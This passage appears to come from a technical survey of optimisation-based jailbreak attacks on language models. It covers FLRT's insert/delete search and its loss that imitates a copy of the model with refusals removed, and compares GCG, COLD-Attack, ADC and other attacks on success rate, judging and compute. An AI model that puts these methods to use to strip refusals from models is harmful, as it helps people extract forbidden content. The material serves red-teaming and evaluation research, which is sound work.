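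The search behaves differently depending on whether the buffer keeps a string after exploring it. In Hayase and colleagues' pseudocode the string stays, so the search returns to it until it finds a better one and never explores lower-ranked strings. But they also describe the buffer as holding unexplored strings, and Thompson and Sklar write that each round "pops" the best one, which normally means removing it. The pseudocode version guarantees that the search never moves to a worse string, but if explored strings are removed, a failed step sends the search to the next best string, which can be worse.

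### A short run on a harmless request

Suppose the forbidden request is again "How do I make pancakes?" and the text after it is initially the single word "Sunday". The losses below are invented, and each step has two candidates instead of 16. Explored strings stay in the buffer.

| Step | Current string (loss) | Candidates (loss) | Next string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunday (6.0) | Append: Sunday notes (5.2)<br>Swap: Kitchen (5.8) | Sunday notes |
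| 2 | Sunday notes (5.2) | Insert: Sunday kitchen notes (4.1)<br>Delete: notes (5.9) | Sunday kitchen notes |
| 3 | Sunday kitchen notes (4.1) | Append: Sunday kitchen notes again (4.4)<br>Swap: Sunday garden notes (4.9) | Sunday kitchen notes |
| 4 | Sunday kitchen notes (4.1) | Delete: kitchen notes (3.6)<br>Insert: Sunday kitchen table notes (4.3) | kitchen notes |

The string grows from one word to three and then shrinks to two. Step 2 inserts "kitchen" between two words and keeps both. A search limited to swaps would have had to overwrite one of them. In this short run, it could have replaced "Sunday" with "kitchen" and still reached the final string, "kitchen notes".

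At step 3, both candidates are worse than the current string. GCG would move to the one with a loss of 4.4, but this search keeps the current string and tries new edits. At step 4, the search lowers the loss by deleting "Sunday", which BEAST could not have done. The word was useful earlier, when the string contained nothing else.

### Two differences from GCG

A prompt search must settle which edits it may make and where its new tokens come from, and these are separate choices. Calling FLRT the editing method describes the first, while calling GCG the gradient method describes the second. HotFlip had already used gradients to choose character insertions and deletions, and a search that only swaps tokens could easily take its new tokens from a language model.

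| Attack | Moves | Source of new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, EPO | Swap | Gradient |
| BEAST | Append | Language model |
| FLRT | Swap, insert, delete, append | Language model |

A comparison of FLRT with GCG therefore can't show whether the edits or the proposals caused the difference in results. Separating their effects would require running FLRT with swaps alone, or with gradients choosing its tokens, while keeping everything else the same, and Thompson and Sklar report neither test.

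The FLRT paper, including its appendices on settings and prompt layouts, describes no gradient-based version of the method, though one may exist elsewhere, perhaps in the released code. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, rebuilt FLRT as a baseline for their own method and mention running "the gradient-free variant only", which implies they knew of another.

There is some evidence on each choice separately. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared two attacks that only swap tokens: PAL, a variant of GCG, and RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. With equal compute, PAL's average rank among 14 methods was about 3 and RAL's about 5, a statistically significant gap. So the gradient helps when the moves are the same. But RAL roughly matched ordinary GCG, so dropping the gradient doesn't necessarily make an attack very weak. RAL also differs from FLRT in that its tokens are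 random rather than plausible.

Skapars and Manino come close to testing whether FLRT's edits help. They gave FLRT and BEAST the same running time to elicit a harmful behaviour from Qwen3.5-4B over 100 simulated conversations. Both methods draw new tokens from a language model, but BEAST only appends them. A judge scored how strongly the behaviour appeared, and the averages were 33.5% for FLRT and 31.7% for BEAST, a difference well within the margin of error. The searches were tiny, though. FLRT ran six steps of eight candidates with two restarts, which leaves little time for edits to accumulate. Its loss also took more compute, so BEAST could run more steps in the same time. The result suggests that edits don't produce a large, immediate gain, but it is weak evidence about a run of 1,000 steps.

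### Imitating a copy that does not refuse

The "student-teacher" part of the name comes from distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). In FLRT, the student is the model under attack, and the search changes only its prompt, not its weights. The teacher is a copy of the same model with its refusals removed by further training. Developers may already have such a version of their own model, often called "helpful-only".

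*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a July 2024 post, describes an early use of the method. One reader thought the method involved altering the target model's internals, and asked why an attacker with an altered copy would not simply use that copy. One of the post's authors replied that someone who only wants an open model's forbidden outputs can do that, and added that the finished attack is only a prompt and the copy is used only to choose its tokens. Thompson and Sklar see the method mainly as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in a model.

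The copy first receives the plain request and writes the beginning of an answer, such as "Here is a simple pancake recipe: 1. Whisk the flour". Call its tokens t₁ to t_K. At each position i, let

- qᵢ(v) be the probability that the copy gives to token v, after reading the plain request and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁
- pᵢ(v) be the probability that the target gives to v, after reading the request with the attack text around it, followed by the same tokens.

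For the first F tokens, FLRT uses an ordinary token-forcing loss, averaged over the tokens:

L_F = (1/F) · Σᵢ Clamp[−log pᵢ(tᵢ)], for i from 1 to F.

For the rest of the answer, it compares the two models' full predictions:

L_D = (1/(K − F)) · Σᵢ Clamp[−Σᵥ qᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)], for i from F + 1 to K.

The quantity inside the second clamp is the cross-entropy between the copy and the target, which is lowest when the target's probabilities equal the copy's. Thompson and Sklar print the two models in the opposite order and omit some minus signs. But they also say that, without the clamp, their loss differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, which is true only in the order used here.

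F was 6 in most experiments with this loss. Forcing the opening makes sense because every later comparison assumes that the target has already produced it.

The second loss deals with models that agree and then refuse. Suppose the attack text contains the words "Here is a simple pancake recipe:" and the target repeats them, but its next word is very likely to be "However", followed by a refusal, and it gives "1" a probability of only 5%. GCG's loss is already close to zero, so its search has nothing left to improve. The copy gives "1" a probability of 95%, so this position alone has a cross-entropy of at least 2.8, and FLRT keeps searching for text that removes the refusal.

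Thompson and colleagues had seen a similar shortcut in their work on fluent prompts, where a search for text that would make "dog" the next word often just repeated "dog" several times. They solved this by rejecting any prompt that contained the word. FLRT allows the target's words but uses a loss that copying the opening can't satisfy.

Zou and colleagues had avoided long targets because these would tie the search to one answer. Comparing the two models' full predictions reduces this problem. Suppose the next word of the recipe could be "Mix", "Whisk" or "Add", and the copy gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. If the target model gives the same probabilities, the cross-entropy is 0.94, its minimum. A token-forcing loss targeting "Whisk" would keep favoring it over "Mix", though either would do. If the target model instead gives 90% to the start of a refusal and divides the remaining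 10% among the three words in the same proportions, the cross-entropy rises to 3.2. FLRT's loss can therefore distinguish a refusal from a different choice of verb. It still follows only one answer, because both models predict each word from the words the copy has already chosen.

An alternative version of the loss matches the models' internal activations instead of their predictions:

L_D = (1/K) · Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h′ᵢ‖²,

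where hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the lists of numbers that the target and the copy hold at one chosen layer when they reach position i. Thompson and Sklar used layer 20, and in these experiments forced only the first token of the answer. Their main results on single requests and their universal prompt both came from matching predictions.

Neither version covers a refusal that begins after the K tokens. A longer comparison would catch more of these refusals but isn't always better. In Skapars and Manino's version, 32 tokens worked better than 16 or 64. Their teacher was the target model itself, prompted to show the behaviour, so the best length could be different when the teacher is a retrained copy.

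Ben-Tov and Sharif tested FLRT's objective without its search. They attacked Gemma-3-12B with MAC, another variant of GCG, and changed only the objective. They ran three searches for each of 15 requests, then tried every resulting suffix on 100 other requests. The median score rose by more than half when they replaced the standard target opening with an answer from a version of the model that complied, and also by more than half when they matched that version's predictions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a realistic answer as the target, which a plain token-forcing loss can also do. The experiment also shows that FLRT's objective can help a search that only swaps tokens.

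### The clamp

The clamp in these formulas is

Clamp[x] = max(x, −ln 0.6).

Since −ln 0.6 is about 0.51, the forcing loss stops falling for a token once its probability reaches 60%. Thompson and Sklar added this floor so the search would spend less effort on tokens that are already likely enough. They generate answers with greedy decoding, which always chooses a token whose probability is above 50%.

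Suppose five of the six opening tokens have a probability of 60% and the sixth has 1%. One edit would raise the five easy tokens to 90%, which lowers an unclamped total by 2.0. Another would raise the difficult token to 5%, which lowers it by 1.6. An unclamped search would select the first edit, even though the model would have produced those five tokens anyway. The clamp removes the gain from that edit, so the search selects the second.

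The clamp affects the comparison of predictions only where the copy gives one next token a fairly high probability. In the example with three verbs, the cross-entropy can't fall below 0.94, so it never reaches the clamp.

### Keeping the text fluent

FLRT adds a penalty for unlikely text to its loss. For a message of M tokens, the penalty is

L_XE = −(1/M) · Σⱼ log p(token j | everything before it),

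which is the logarithm of the message's perplexity. It covers everything the user sends, including the request. A weight, C_XE, sets how much it counts. It was 0.2 in the main experiments and as high as 0.9 in others.

Jain and colleagues had added a similar penalty to GCG in 2023, but a windowed perplexity filter still caught most of the resulting suffixes. FLRT has an advantage because a language model proposes its candidates, so many are already plausible words. GCG's shortlist doesn't account for fluency unless the penalty is part of the gradient, and even then the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a token.

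Thompson and colleagues had found on their harmless targets that making a prompt more fluent can make it less effective. One 12-token prompt with a perplexity of 72 failed to make "dog" the most likely next word, but a version with one word changed and a perplexity of 91 succeeded. Less fluent prompts gave "dog" a bigger lead over the next best word, with diminishing returns. Going from a perplexity of 208 to 18,840 raised the lead from 3.2 to 4.6 in the model's raw scores. The right balance varied with the target, so EPO kept eight prompts, each with a different penalty strength. FLRT uses one strength for the whole run.

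The search soon lowered perplexity without making the attacks readable. It repeated the same token dozens of times, because a language model gives a token higher probability after several recent repetitions. It also found nonsense to which the target model assigned high probability. One such attack had a perplexity of only 17.6 under Llama-2-7B.

Thompson and Sklar discouraged this nonsense by averaging the penalty over several models. In some attacks on Llama-2, they added the small models Phi-3 and Pythia-410M. Suppose a string has a perplexity of 18 under Llama-2 but 1,100 under each of the others. Averaging the logarithms gives a combined perplexity of about 280, so the string loses most of its advantage. A search can still exploit errors that all the models share, but these are harder to find.

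To discourage repetition, they add a second penalty:

L_rep = (C_rep/M) · Σᵥ (nᵥ − 1)^1.5,

where nᵥ is the number of times token v appears, and the sum covers every token in the message. Using a token twice costs 1 unit, using it five times costs 8, and using it ten times costs 27. The penalty treats all tokens alike, so it also punishes ordinary repetition of "the" and "a", a flaw that Thompson and Sklar acknowledge.

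FLRT usually sets C_rep to 1.8 times C_XE. A swap that repeats a token for the first time is then worthwhile only if it lowers the message's total negative log probability by more than 1.8. That means making the whole message at least six times as likely (e^1.8 is about 6).

Skapars and Manino tested both penalties in their version and switched them off. They found that the perplexity penalty needed extra forward passes and rewarded the repetition it was supposed to prevent, while the repetition penalty brought no gain. Their aim was to elicit a behaviour, so they would not have counted more readable text alone as a gain.

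Thompson and Sklar's main experiments on single requests used only the target model to measure perplexity and had no repetition penalty. The resulting attacks often repeat tokens. Their perplexities are low enough that a simple filter based on that model would let many of them through, but this doesn't show that a person would mistake them for ordinary writing.

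## FLRT against GCG: success rate, runtime and what explains the gap

FLRT got Llama-2-7B to comply with 96% of the requests in AdvBench, using text with a perplexity of about 33. Thompson and Sklar compare this with 56% for GCG, at a perplexity above 100,000. But the two figures come from different experiments. FLRT also differs from GCG in its loss, text length and source of new tokens, so the 40-point gap doesn't measure the effect of insertions and deletions alone.

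### FLRT's results

Thompson and Sklar recommend Llama-2-7B for comparing attacks because anyone can download it, it refuses firmly, and many teams have reported AdvBench results on it. Their comparison includes GCG, AutoDAN, BEAST, ASETF (which translates GCG's gibberish into fluent text) and AdvPrompter (which trains a language model to write the attacks).

It also includes COLD-Attack, which they considered the best earlier method for finding fluent attacks with white-box access. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, describe a search that gives every position in the suffix a score for each token in the vocabulary. (They are a different group from the one behind GBDA.) Each step changes all the scores at once:

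new scores = old scores − η · (gradient of E) + random noise,

where η is the step size and E adds up the token-forcing loss and penalties for unwanted features such as disfluent text. A language model helps turn the scores into words only at the end, so the search neither swaps tokens one by one nor inserts and deletes them.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| FLRT | 96.0% | 32.9 |
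| COLD-Attack | 67.1% | 26.5 |
| GCG | 56.0% | over 100,000 |
| ASETF | 37.0% | 32.6 |
| AutoDAN | 31.0% | 769.3 |
| AdvPrompter | 23.4% | 86.8 |
| BEAST | 12.0% | "low" |

FLRT did about as well on three other models when it ran a separate search for each request:

| Target | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.4% | 12.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 96.0% | 32.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 95.4% | 287.4 |
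| Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 32.7 |

The high figure for Phi-3 means that FLRT doesn't produce low-perplexity text on every model. The perplexities may also understate how unusual the text is, because they were measured with the target model, which also guided the search. A filter based on another model could assign the text a much higher perplexity.

Thompson and Sklar also looked for a universal prompt, using ten requests and three models. At each step, the search picked one of the models and one of the requests at random when proposing new tokens. The finished prompt had these success rates on new requests:

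| Model | Used in the search? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | yes | 90% |
| Vicuna-7B | yes | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini | yes | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | no | 69% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | no | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | no | 14% |
| GPT-4o | no | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | no | 3% |

On Phi-3 the prompt worked on only six of the ten requests used in the search. Thompson and Sklar suspect those ten were harder than average by chance. The 3% success rate on Llama-3-8B reflects a failure of transfer. FLRT can break that model, since prompts made for it succeeded on 93.5% of requests.

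### Two different experiments

GCG's 56% matches the figure in its original paper, from July 2023. The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | GCG | FLRT |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 520 |
| Judge | refusal phrases | GPT-4o |
| Length of attack text | 20 tokens | variable, with no set limit |
| Steps | 500 | 1,400 |
| Candidates per step | 512 | 16 |
| Candidates in total | 256,000 | 22,400 |
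| Goal | a fixed opening | the predictions of a copy that complies |
| Fluency penalty | no | yes |

Chance can't explain the gap. With 100 requests, a result of 56% is compatible with a true rate between about 46% and 65%.

The change of judge probably doesn't explain the gap either. Thompson and Sklar had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and relevance, and required a rating above 0.8, which is a much stricter test than checking that the answer contains no refusal phrase. GCG would probably have scored below 56% with the same judge.

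Whether the cutoff of 0.8 matters to FLRT's result depends on how GPT-4o spread its ratings. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only the top rating gave 1.3%. With a different prompt and a scale from 0 to 10, moving the cutoff only varied the success rate between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most ratings fell at the two ends.

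It may be impossible to repeat FLRT's grading exactly, because OpenAI can change or withdraw the judge model, GPT-4o. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, avoids this problem by using a judge built from Llama 2 13B, which anyone can keep and run.

The perplexities aren't comparable either. Thompson and Sklar measured the whole message, including the request, while some earlier papers measured only the attack text. Guo and colleagues ran the older attacks and, using Vicuna-7B, measured perplexities of 5,740 for GCG's text and 152 for AutoDAN's. Both are far below the figures in FLRT's comparison, but GCG's text is still obvious gibberish.

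The gap is much smaller for universal prompts. GCG's universal suffix had already reached 84% on new requests to Llama-2, against 90% for FLRT. GCG's figure came from a lenient judge and an attack on only one model, whereas FLRT's prompt had to work on three models and stay fairly fluent. But FLRT's prompt could use 200 to 250 tokens, compared with 20 for GCG's suffix.

### GCG with newer judges

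The closest thing to a fair comparison is a test by Guo and colleagues. They ran GCG on Llama-2-7B with 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to cover many topics with little duplication, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

| Attack | Refusal-phrase judge | GPT-4 judge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | – |
| GCG | 90% | 68% | 5,740 |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 82% | 28% | 1,142 |
| AutoDAN | 92% | 68% | 152 |
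| COLD-Attack | 92% | 66% | 25 |

Under the same judge, GCG, AutoDAN and COLD-Attack have nearly the same success rate. In FLRT's comparison their rates are 56%, 31% and 67%, so the ranking of the attacks below FLRT probably reflects differences between the experiments more than between the attacks.

With GCG's success rate at 68%, FLRT's lead shrinks from 40 points to 28. GCG's true rate in this test could be anywhere from about 54% to 79%, which is still well below FLRT's 96%.

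GCG might have done better with full runs, because Guo and colleagues stopped each search as soon as the model's answer contained no refusal phrase. If the forbidden request were for a pancake recipe, the search would have stopped at "Sure, pancakes are delicious", even though more steps might have produced the recipe. On Mistral-7B, GCG passed the phrase test on every request but passed the GPT-4 evaluation on only 42%.

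GCG had much lower success rates on Llama-2-7B in other tests, such as the 3% in JailbreakBench. Wan and colleagues ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests, and one of the researchers read every answer and counted 4.2% of the attacks as successful. But their search tested only 6,400 candidates (64 per step for 100 steps), one fortieth as many as the original GCG search.

Eight automated judges also scored the same answers. For Llama-2, the success rates ranged from 3.5% to 6.7%, with the refusal-phrase judge's among the highest. The original experiment used the same kind of judge and requests from the same benchmark, and found 56%. The smaller search is the most obvious reason for the fall from 56% to 6.7%, and it matters far more here than the choice of judge. A small GCG run is weak evidence of how GCG would compare with FLRT's 1,400 steps.

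Changing the judge can reverse a close comparison. Wan and colleagues found GCG about equally successful on Llama-2 and Llama-3-8B when a person judged the answers. The HarmBench classifier gave a higher success rate on Llama-2, while OpenAI's moderation service gave a higher one on Llama-3, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned weapons.

Large gaps between attacks seem less likely to depend on the choice of judge. The same study included an attack that edits the model's internals to disable refusal, and every judge scored it far above GCG, though the lead varied from 58 to 91 points. FLRT's advantage over the original GCG result would therefore probably survive a change of judge, even if its size changed.

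In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) tested GCG on three other models, using 100 JailbreakBench requests and a Gemma 4 model as the judge. GCG succeeded on 54% of requests to Vicuna-7B, 53% to Zephyr-7B and 46% to Mistral-7B. On Vicuna, GCG had reached 99% in its original experiment, and FLRT reached 99.4%. JailbreakBench's requests are harder than AdvBench's, and Menon and Cheng ran GCG for only 250 steps, so their results can't be compared directly with FLRT's. They suggest, however, that FLRT's near-perfect score on Vicuna would also fall on harder requests.

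### Runtime and cost

FLRT took 15 minutes per request on an H100, a fast data-centre graphics processor. Published times for GCG are longer, but come from slower hardware:

| Attack | Target | Hardware | Steps | Minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLRT | 7B and 8B models | H100 | 1,400 | 15 |
| FLRT | Phi-3-mini | H100 | 1,400 | 10 |
| GCG, in TROPT | Gemma-3-12B | A6000 | 500 | about 60 |
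| GCG, in nanoGCG | Gemma-3-12B | A6000 | 500 | about 149 |
| GCG | Vicuna-7B | V100 | up to 500 | 157 |
| GCG | Llama-2-7B | V100 | up to 500 | 235 |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2-7B | V100 | – | 353 |
| COLD-Attack | Llama-2-7B | V100 | 2,000 | 15 |

The two A6000 times are for the same algorithm. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran both programs with identical settings on 15 requests, three times each, and the average final losses were almost equal, at 0.60 for TROPT and 0.63 for nanoGCG. They attribute TROPT's speed-up to engineering improvements. For example, nanoGCG wastes time by repeatedly clearing the graphics processor's memory cache. If two programs for one algorithm can differ 2.5-fold in speed, a similar difference between two attacks may be due entirely to the code.

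Guo and colleagues ran all the attacks on the same V100 hardware, so their times allow a fairer comparison. COLD-Attack was about 16 times as fast as GCG on Llama-2 and produced eight candidate prompts per run. The GCG times still cover different amounts of work. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B are the same size, so GCG probably finished sooner on Vicuna because it stopped early more often.

These studies include no such test of FLRT and GCG. An H100 is several times as fast as an A6000 or a V100, which could account for much or all of FLRT's shorter time. FLRT tested about 25 candidates per second on its H100. GCG tested roughly 29 per second in nanoGCG and 71 in TROPT, on a slower processor and a larger model. FLRT's longer text and small batches probably explain its low rate.

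Counting operations gives a different picture from counting minutes. If the message, template and answer add up to 300 tokens, FLRT's 22,400 forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model cost about

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 300 × 22,400 ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

A full GCG run on a model of that size, with 100 tokens per pass, takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, so FLRT would use roughly a quarter as much compute. This estimate is rough because the true amount depends on how long the text grows, and it leaves out training the copy that doesn't refuse. That training uses only 2,500 examples, and an attacker needs to do it only once per model.

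Thompson and Sklar nevertheless call FLRT slower than existing automated tools, mainly because it has to produce readable text as well as a successful attack. FLRT's 15 minutes is the length of a fixed run. The search normally succeeds long before the run ends and uses the remaining time to make the text more fluent. For more readable attacks, they added two more models to the fluency measure and ran the search for 45 minutes or an hour.

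"Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming", the paper that introduced FLRT, estimates that attacking a model of about 7 billion parameters costs less than $1 per request. Each attack takes 15 minutes on an H100, which implies a price below $4 an hour. Attacking all 520 AdvBench requests on one such model would take 130 hours on an H100.

The universal prompt took 15 hours on one H100, as long as 60 single-request attacks. The loss had mostly settled after three hours, but Thompson and Sklar kept the search running to see whether it would improve further. A universal prompt therefore uses less GPU time for anyone with more than a few dozen requests, and this one covered three models.

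The number of steps is a poor measure of cost, although it is easy to report. Menon and Cheng propose a success rate with a discount for long attacks. Each request scores

max(0, S − 0.2 · (K/N)²),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, N is the maximum number of steps, and K is the number of steps after the first. For GCG, they count K only up to the step that found the suffix with the lowest loss. The score treats a GCG step with hundreds of candidates as a single step. By step count, FLRT's 1,400 steps would look nearly three times as expensive as GCG's 500, even though FLRT tests less than a tenth as many candidates.

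The discount lowered GCG's score on Vicuna from 54% to 45.3%, a reduction of about 16%, where the maximum is 20%. This means that successful GCG runs typically found their best suffix nearly 90% of the way through the 250 steps. The figure is almost the same for the other two models. Many of the searches were evidently still improving when they ended, so longer runs would probably have reached a lower loss, though not necessarily produced more jailbreaks.

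### Which part of FLRT helps?

Thompson and Sklar changed GCG's moves, token proposals, loss and text length at the same time, and also added a buffer. They do not report a success rate without the buffer.

The effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the edits because FLRT's edits made the text longer. The single-request runs began with insertions only, and insertions were then twice as likely as deletions until step 1,300. Only the last 100 steps used insertions, deletions and swaps equally. Any benefit from length alone isn't evidence for editing, since GCG could start with a longer suffix.

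The long passage before the request in the universal prompt clearly contributes to its success. Cutting more and more of it lowered the success rate on Llama-2 to 76%, then 54%, and finally 43% with none of it left. But a prompt that was short from the start might do better than one shortened afterwards.

The fluency penalty probably lowered FLRT's success rate. When Guo and colleagues added such a penalty to GCG, its success on Llama-2 fell from 68% to 28%, and the text still had a perplexity above 1,000. FLRT reached 96% with a similar penalty, so its other changes must raise success by more than the gap between FLRT and plain GCG. Insertion and deletion are not necessarily responsible for that gain, since COLD-Attack kept the text at a fixed length and succeeded on 66% of the same requests with a perplexity of 25.

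There is better evidence that FLRT's loss function explains part of the gap. In a test by Ben-Tov and Sharif, the loss also strengthened a search that only swapped tokens, so at least some of FLRT's advantage doesn't depend on inserting or deleting tokens.

### FLRT beside an append-only search

Skapars and Manino compared FLRT with BEAST, which can only append tokens, while developing their own method, BLOOM-WILT. BLOOM-WILT extends BLOOM, a tool that uses one language model, the auditor, to test another. Given a description of a behaviour, such as bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation, the auditor generates scenarios that might provoke it. The auditor then writes the user's messages in each conversation and scores how strongly the target model showed the behaviour. The score is lower if those messages requested the behaviour directly.

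This differs from an ordinary jailbreak test. The attacker wants the model to do something unprompted, so there may be no refusal to overcome. FLRT and BEAST each added a suffix to the messages the auditor had drafted. The main comparison used one harmful behaviour, Qwen3.5-4B as the target, and 100 scenarios of three turns each. A Gemma 4 model gave the original scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 later rated the same conversations:

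| Method | Gemma 4 score | Claude Sonnet 4.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary conversation | 23.5% | – |
| Best of eight ordinary conversations | 51.0% | 44.3% |
| BEAST | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| FLRT | 33.5% | 33.4% |
| G-PAIR | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| LogitTilt | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| WILT | 100.0% | 94.1% |

In G-PAIR, the auditor revises its approach after reading earlier conversations and their scores. LogitTilt changes how the software picks the target's words, without changing the user's messages. It adds the model's normal log probabilities to those it gives when told to show the behaviour, so words that are likely in both cases become more likely. WILT combines LogitTilt with G-PAIR. Someone who can only type messages could not use LogitTilt or WILT, so the scores of these two methods don't measure the limits of prompt search.

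All the methods except the single ordinary conversation had the same running time. Eight rounds of ordinary conversations took about 50 minutes for 100 scenarios on two A6000s, an average of 30 seconds per scenario. FLRT's original experiments allowed 15 minutes per request on a much faster processor.

Skapars and Manino therefore had to shrink the search from 22,400 candidates in the original to 96. Each candidate applied its chosen edit three times, so a restart could build on at most 18 edits in six steps. On average, half of these were appends, as in BEAST, so there was hardly any text for insertions or deletions to repair.

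FLRT's loss combined a term for matching the predictions of the teacher, a prompted copy of the target, with a term for forcing the teacher's exact words. In tuning runs, weighting the forcing term half as much as the matching term worked better than weighting them equally or dropping the forcing term. Most other settings made less difference than changing the random seed.

Switching off the fluency and repetition penalties made FLRT's search less constrained, but it also removed the fluency that FLRT is named for. The suffixes from both searches were repetitive and ungrammatical, and easy to tell from a real user's writing.

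Skapars and Manino conclude that FLRT's slower loss brought no benefit when BEAST could use the same time to search more. Because their experiment changed the moves and the loss together, it can't rule out that one of FLRT's changes helped and another hurt. The second judge's identical scores make a large net advantage unlikely in searches this small.

Both searches also did worse than repeated sampling, which here meant having eight conversations and keeping the best one. Choosing the best conversation by its Gemma 4 score inflates that score, but repeated sampling kept its lead under the second judge. In five further combinations of model and behaviour, the searches again mostly matched or trailed it. With half a minute per scenario, an attacker gains more from repeated sampling than from either search. FLRT's 96% came from searches that had more than 200 times as many candidates and far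 more text to edit.

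## 2024 to 2026: better replacement attacks and comparisons at equal compute

FLRT's lead is over the original 2023 version of GCG. By 2026, researchers had published dozens of successors that search more efficiently while keeping the suffix at a fixed length. One of them, ADC, matched FLRT's 96% success rate on AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B without inserting or deleting tokens. Two 2026 benchmarks, neither of which includes FLRT's search, run many of these attacks with equal compute, which helps to distinguish better algorithms from more generous settings.

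### Choosing better swaps

GCG computes a new gradient at each step and discards the old one. Since the gradient ranks tokens poorly, a token may reach the top of a shortlist by accident. MAC, which Yihao Zhang and Zeming Wei introduced in 2024, steadies the ranking by averaging gradients over several steps. It builds its shortlists from a running average m, which it updates at each step:

m ← μm + (1 − μ)g,

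where g is the current gradient and μ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the older gradients fade. Researchers call this momentum.

Suppose μ is 0.6 and the current gradient has an entry of −3 for "butter" and −2 for "kitchen". GCG ranks "butter" higher because a more negative entry predicts a larger fall in loss. But if the running averages were +1 for "butter" and −2 for "kitchen", the new averages are −0.6 and −2, so MAC ranks "kitchen" higher. Older gradients stay relevant because each step changes only one token, and averaging them takes almost no compute.

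PAL, by Sitawarin and colleagues (2024), was designed to attack models whose gradients are hidden. It gets gradients from a downloaded proxy model and only losses from the target. An attacker who has the target's weights can use the target as its own proxy, which reduces PAL to GCG with slightly different sampling of candidates. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, PAL evaluated 128 candidates per step and GCG evaluated 512, so PAL could run about four times as many steps with the same compute.

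Probe Sampling, also from 2024, reduces the compute needed to evaluate a large batch. A small language model scores the candidates, and the target measures only the promising ones. If the target has 7 billion parameters and the small model has 0.5 billion, scoring 512 candidates with the small model takes about as much compute as 37 passes through the target. If the target then measures the best 64, the step takes the equivalent of about 101 passes instead of 512. The method depends on the two models ranking candidates similarly. Otherwise, the small model discards the best swaps before the target measures them.

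### Changing several tokens at once

MAC, PAL and Probe Sampling all change one token per step. I-GCG, by Jia and colleagues, combines the best few swaps in a batch. Suppose the suffix "a b c d" has a loss of 4.0, and the batch includes "x b c d" at 3.4 and "a b y d" at 3.5. Combining the two swaps gives "x b y d". If they help independently, the loss falls to about 2.9 in one step instead of two. But the swaps may interfere with each other, so the search has to compute the combined suffix's loss before accepting it.

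Combining swaps in this way is a poor substitute for insertion. Shifting a phrase by one place requires several swaps at once, many of which raise the loss when made individually. Those swaps would seldom be among the best few in a batch, so I-GCG would seldom combine them.

I-GCG also varies the target openings and starts its search on hard requests from suffixes that worked on easier ones. The evidence that the full method beats GCG is mixed. When Xiao and colleagues searched for universal suffixes on Llama-2-7B, GCG's suffixes worked on 43.7% of test requests and I-GCG's on 29.8%. On seven other models, the two averaged 52.5% and 52.7%.

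Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), went further and adjusted every position at once. Their attack, ADC, is a continuous relaxation like GBDA and PEZ, which had almost completely failed on Llama-2. Such methods search over blends of tokens, and Hu and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they replaced a finished blend with its heaviest token. ADC therefore narrows the blends gradually during the search. Each step has four parts:

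1. The model reads a blend of token embeddings at each of the 20 suffix positions. The weights in each blend are non-negative and add up to 1.
2. The search computes the gradient of the loss and adjusts all the weights, using momentum.
3. At each position, it keeps the S largest weights, sets the others to zero and rescales.
4. It takes the heaviest token at each position and tests the resulting real suffix.

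The limit S depends on how well the search is doing. If w is the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly, then S = eʷ:

| Target tokens still wrong | Tokens allowed in each blend |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | about 148 |
| 2 | about 7.4 |
| 1 | about 2.7 |
| 0 | 1 |

When the model gets ten target tokens wrong, the limit hardly restricts the search over a vocabulary of 32,000. Once the model predicts the whole target correctly, every blend must shrink to a single real token. A fractional limit is an average across positions, so at 2.7, about 14 of the 20 positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two.

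On Llama-2, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of requests when the limit on tokens per position adapted. With a fixed limit, it succeeded on 29.0% at one token, 62.3% at two and none at three. Hu and colleagues set momentum to 0.99, and without it success fell to 4.0%.

Blending might also avoid the obstacle that motivates insertion. In the earlier example with letters, GCG had to replace six letters one at a time. ADC could shift weight from the old letter to the new one at all six positions at once. A fixed length therefore does not by itself force a search to change one token at a time, though the intermediate blends might also have a high loss, and nobody has tested this case.

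### What ADC saves

ADC runs 16 searches from different random starts, each for up to 5,000 steps. Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Hu and colleagues count the backward pass as equal to a forward pass because the attack needs gradients for the input, not for the model's weights. The total is therefore at most 16 × 5,000 × 3 = 240,000 passes, or 93% of a full GCG run.

A second version, ADC+, runs only eight searches. If they fail, it passes the suffix with the lowest loss to GCG for 100 steps. This brings the maximum cost down to 67% of GCG's. Hu and colleagues compared all three attacks on 520 AdvBench requests, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge, and on 574 exact strings:

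| Model | Attack | Requests | Exact strings | Minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 53.8% | 41.3% | 20.6 |
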